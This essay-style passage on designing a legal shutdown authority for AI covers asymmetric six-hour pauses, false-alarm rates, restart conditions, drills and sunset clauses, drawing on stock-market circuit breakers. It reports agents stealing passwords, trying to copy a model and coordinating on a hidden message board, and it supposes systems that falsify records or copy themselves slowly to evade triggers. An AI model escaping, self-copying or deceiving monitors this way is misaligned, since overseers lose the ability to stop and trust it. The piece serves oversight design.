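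Companies need written rules too. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that firms without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". Vermeer said incentives are "just not aligned" with using a switch, even where building one is trivial. If a rule requires the engineer on call to stop the system, the engineer doesn't have to weigh the company's losses during the emergency.

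### A pause that one person can start and only a group can extend

Some emergencies will still require judgement, and then the best rule for ordering a stop differs from the best rule for continuing one. Under an asymmetric design, any one of five officials, each from a different body, could order a six-hour pause. It would end automatically unless three of the five voted to extend it.

A false order does far less harm if it soon expires. In the earlier model, when any one of five officials could order a stop, 41% of groundless alarms led to a false order. Suppose each false pause lasts six hours, and a majority wrongly extends it for another 72 hours after 0.9% of groundless alarms. The average groundless alarm then causes about three hours of needless downtime. If a single official instead wrongly ordered a shutdown after 10% of groundless alarms, and each shutdown lasted 18 days like the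 June order, the average would be about 43 hours.

Those figures assume that the five make mistakes independently. If one groundless alarm in 20 came with a report that fooled all five, and they judged the other 19 as before, the asymmetric design would cause about seven hours of needless downtime, which is still much less than 43.

In an invented example, a developer's monitoring shows that agents built on a public model are using stolen passwords. The duty officer is one of the five officials.

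| Hours after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The alarm reaches the duty officer |
| 0:20 | The officer orders a six-hour pause, and the developer starts moving customers to an earlier model |
| 1:50 | The developer confirms that the agents have stopped, and the six hours begin |
| 5:50 | The five officials meet to consider the investigators' first findings |
| 7:50 | The pause ends unless three of the five have voted to extend it by 72 hours |
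| 79:50 | An extended pause ends unless three of the five have found in writing that the danger is real |

If the investigators discover that an employee lent the agents the passwords and forgot to record it, only one official votes to extend the pause, so the model comes back on 7 hours and 50 minutes after the alarm, having been off for six hours. If the investigators find that the agents stole the passwords and have been trying to copy the model, the group extends the pause by 72 hours, which would be long enough for the emergency review that Rasser proposes.

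If nobody could have acted before the group met, the order would have come five and a half hours later. Harm that doubled every hour would have grown about 45-fold in that time.

The six-hour pause should start when the stop is confirmed, not when it is ordered. In June, Anthropic took 4 hours and 38 minutes to cut off its users, so a six-hour pause that began with the order would have left the models off for only 1 hour and 22 minutes. Counting from the order could also let a company wait out a short pause by complying slowly.

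The design would also let the same official get around the time limit by ordering a new pause when the first expired. The circuit breaker rules prevent something similar by allowing the 7% and 13% halts only once a day each. An AI law could require new evidence and a second official's agreement before anyone paused the same system again over the same incident.

The group can also end a pause too soon. In the earlier model, a majority failed to recognise 5.8% of real emergencies. Several hours of investigation should reduce that figure, because the officials would know more than they did when the alarm came. But an AI system that was falsifying its records might use those hours to make itself look harmless.

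### Who may switch the system back on?

A restart that comes too early can undo the stop. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after it took the compromised system offline in July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. Its leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, so they restarted the tests without understanding what had gone wrong.

Stock exchanges and nuclear regulators have opposite rules on restarting. Trading resumes 15 minutes after a halt, and nobody has to prove that the fall is over. In March 2020, the index fell further at some point after each of the four halts. A reactor that has exceeded a safety limit must stay off until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises a restart, and its operator must record the cause and what it has done to prevent it happening again.

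An AI authority could use both rules. A pause based on suspicion would end by default, as a trading halt does. If the group found in writing that the danger was real, the system would stay off until its developer showed that a restart was safe. To prevent that from becoming a permanent ban, the group would have to answer a restart request within a fixed time, and would need a court's approval to keep the system off for more than 30 days.

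The developer should have to show that:

- investigators know the cause;
- someone has accounted for every running copy and cancelled every stolen password;
- an outside tester has tried to repeat the failure and could not;
- monitoring would now catch the same behaviour.

Accounting for all the copies could take longest. After its alert of 19 July, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last version of the model involved. Meanwhile, a developer could restart a harmless part of the service, or offer an earlier model if testers had found that it didn't have the same flaw. The developer could then restore the full system in stages, starting with a small group of closely monitored users.

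Neither the developer nor the officer who ordered the pause should make the final decision alone. The developer loses money every day the system is off, and the officer may not want to admit a mistake. The group of five could decide after hearing from the outside tester. The same rule should cover an internal test that has affected outsiders, since the tests that OpenAI restarted in July had no customers.

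### Practising the stop and the restart

Drills can expose faults in a plan that looks sound on paper. The organisations that distribute US share prices test the circuit breakers four times a year, and every exchange must take part in at least two of the tests. In 2019, while preparing a drill for the morning after a full-day halt, the exchanges discovered they planned to reopen in different ways. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020.

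Those are simulations, whereas the regular five-minute shutdowns that ControlAI wants would stop real systems and so also show whether a hospital's fallback worked. But everyone would know the date in advance, and the AI systems would presumably not resist, so the drills would reveal little about detection or attribution. A first drill could cover one model in one region, since a failed restart across the whole industry would cause the disruption that the authority exists to prevent.

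An AI authority could run simpler tests much more often. ControlAI notes that operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline send a test message every hour. The authority could send one to every large developer's duty desk each day, and occasionally stage a realistic, unannounced alarm on a weekend. Weekend testing seems important because some of Hugging Face's most serious warnings in July came on a Saturday.

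Governments have held some AI exercises. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, has held two tabletop exercises on AI, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The first, in June 2024, was also the federal government's first with industry. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. A simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* came closer to the emergency that a shutdown authority would face. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference, and had little time to respond. Tabletop exercises like CISA's are discussions, so they cannot show whether a model would actually stop.

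Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been working through scenarios for the political revolt that might follow a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the companies hope to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major incident within six to 12 months. If they are right, a legislature that waits until after the incident to write a shutdown law will have the companies' proposals ready but little time to examine them.

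### Could people or AI systems game the triggers?

People who know what a written trigger covers can try to avoid setting it off. A developer might describe an escape as part of a planned test, and an AI system that knew the rules might copy itself slowly enough to stay below a threshold. The authority could publish the kinds of event that justify a pause but keep the exact monitoring settings secret. It could also use several unrelated signs, so that avoiding one would not be enough. The officer's milder powers over unlisted dangers would cover some of the cases these measures missed.

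Someone could also set off a trigger on purpose, for instance to shut down a model that a rival or a hospital relied on. The six-hour limit would reduce what the attacker gained but not remove the incentive.

Stock traders also worry about a "magnet effect", in which investors sell faster as the market nears a threshold, to get out before trading halts. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee cited evidence of this from China and recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of the effect in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell just over 6% and rebounded before reaching 7%. On the four days with halts, it fell more than 7% but never reached the second threshold of 13%.

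That is reassuring about share prices but is little evidence about AI. A company that saw a pause coming might rush to finish a training run, and a system trying to escape might move sooner. Stopping the system without advance notice would leave less time for either. In June, by contrast, the government warned Anthropic hours before the order arrived.

### Would people stop taking the pauses seriously?

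If only one alarm in 100 were real, about one in 42 pauses ordered under this rule would be justified. Engineers who had been through 41 needless pauses might respond slowly to the next one, and customers might press the government to abolish the power.

The best remedy for too many false alarms is to adjust the triggers. The exchanges raised their thresholds within six months of the unnecessary halt in October 1997. An AI authority could publish how many pauses lapsed and how many the group extended, which would show when a trigger needed changing. It could also start with measures most users would hardly notice, such as suspending one agent.

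Experience with halts can make people more willing to accept them, though it can also make people dismissive. Some of the experts who reviewed the March 2020 trading halts doubted after the first one that it made sense to stop the market so early in the day, but they changed their minds as they saw more halts. Shares also reopened fastest after the fourth halt, which the Working Group attributed partly to practice. All four halts followed severe market falls, though, so they are poor evidence of how people would react to a long series of false alarms.

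### Would a temporary power become permanent?

The exchanges introduced the current version of the circuit breakers in 2012 as a pilot. It was still running nine years later, when the Working Group recommended making it permanent without changes. The group had good reason to, since it thought the rules had worked. But the example suggests that a legislature should write a temporary shutdown law as carefully as one it expects to keep, because the temporary law may also become permanent.

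An expiry clause on each order ends a particular pause but leaves the power in place, and a president who appointed all five officials might find three of them willing to renew any pause he wanted. Different bodies should therefore choose the officials, and the law itself should expire after a few years unless the legislature passes it again. Before that vote, legislators should see a list of every pause, with the evidence for it and the disruption it caused users. The list should also include alarms that nobody acted on, because a record of pauses alone would show false alarms but omit real warnings that were ignored.
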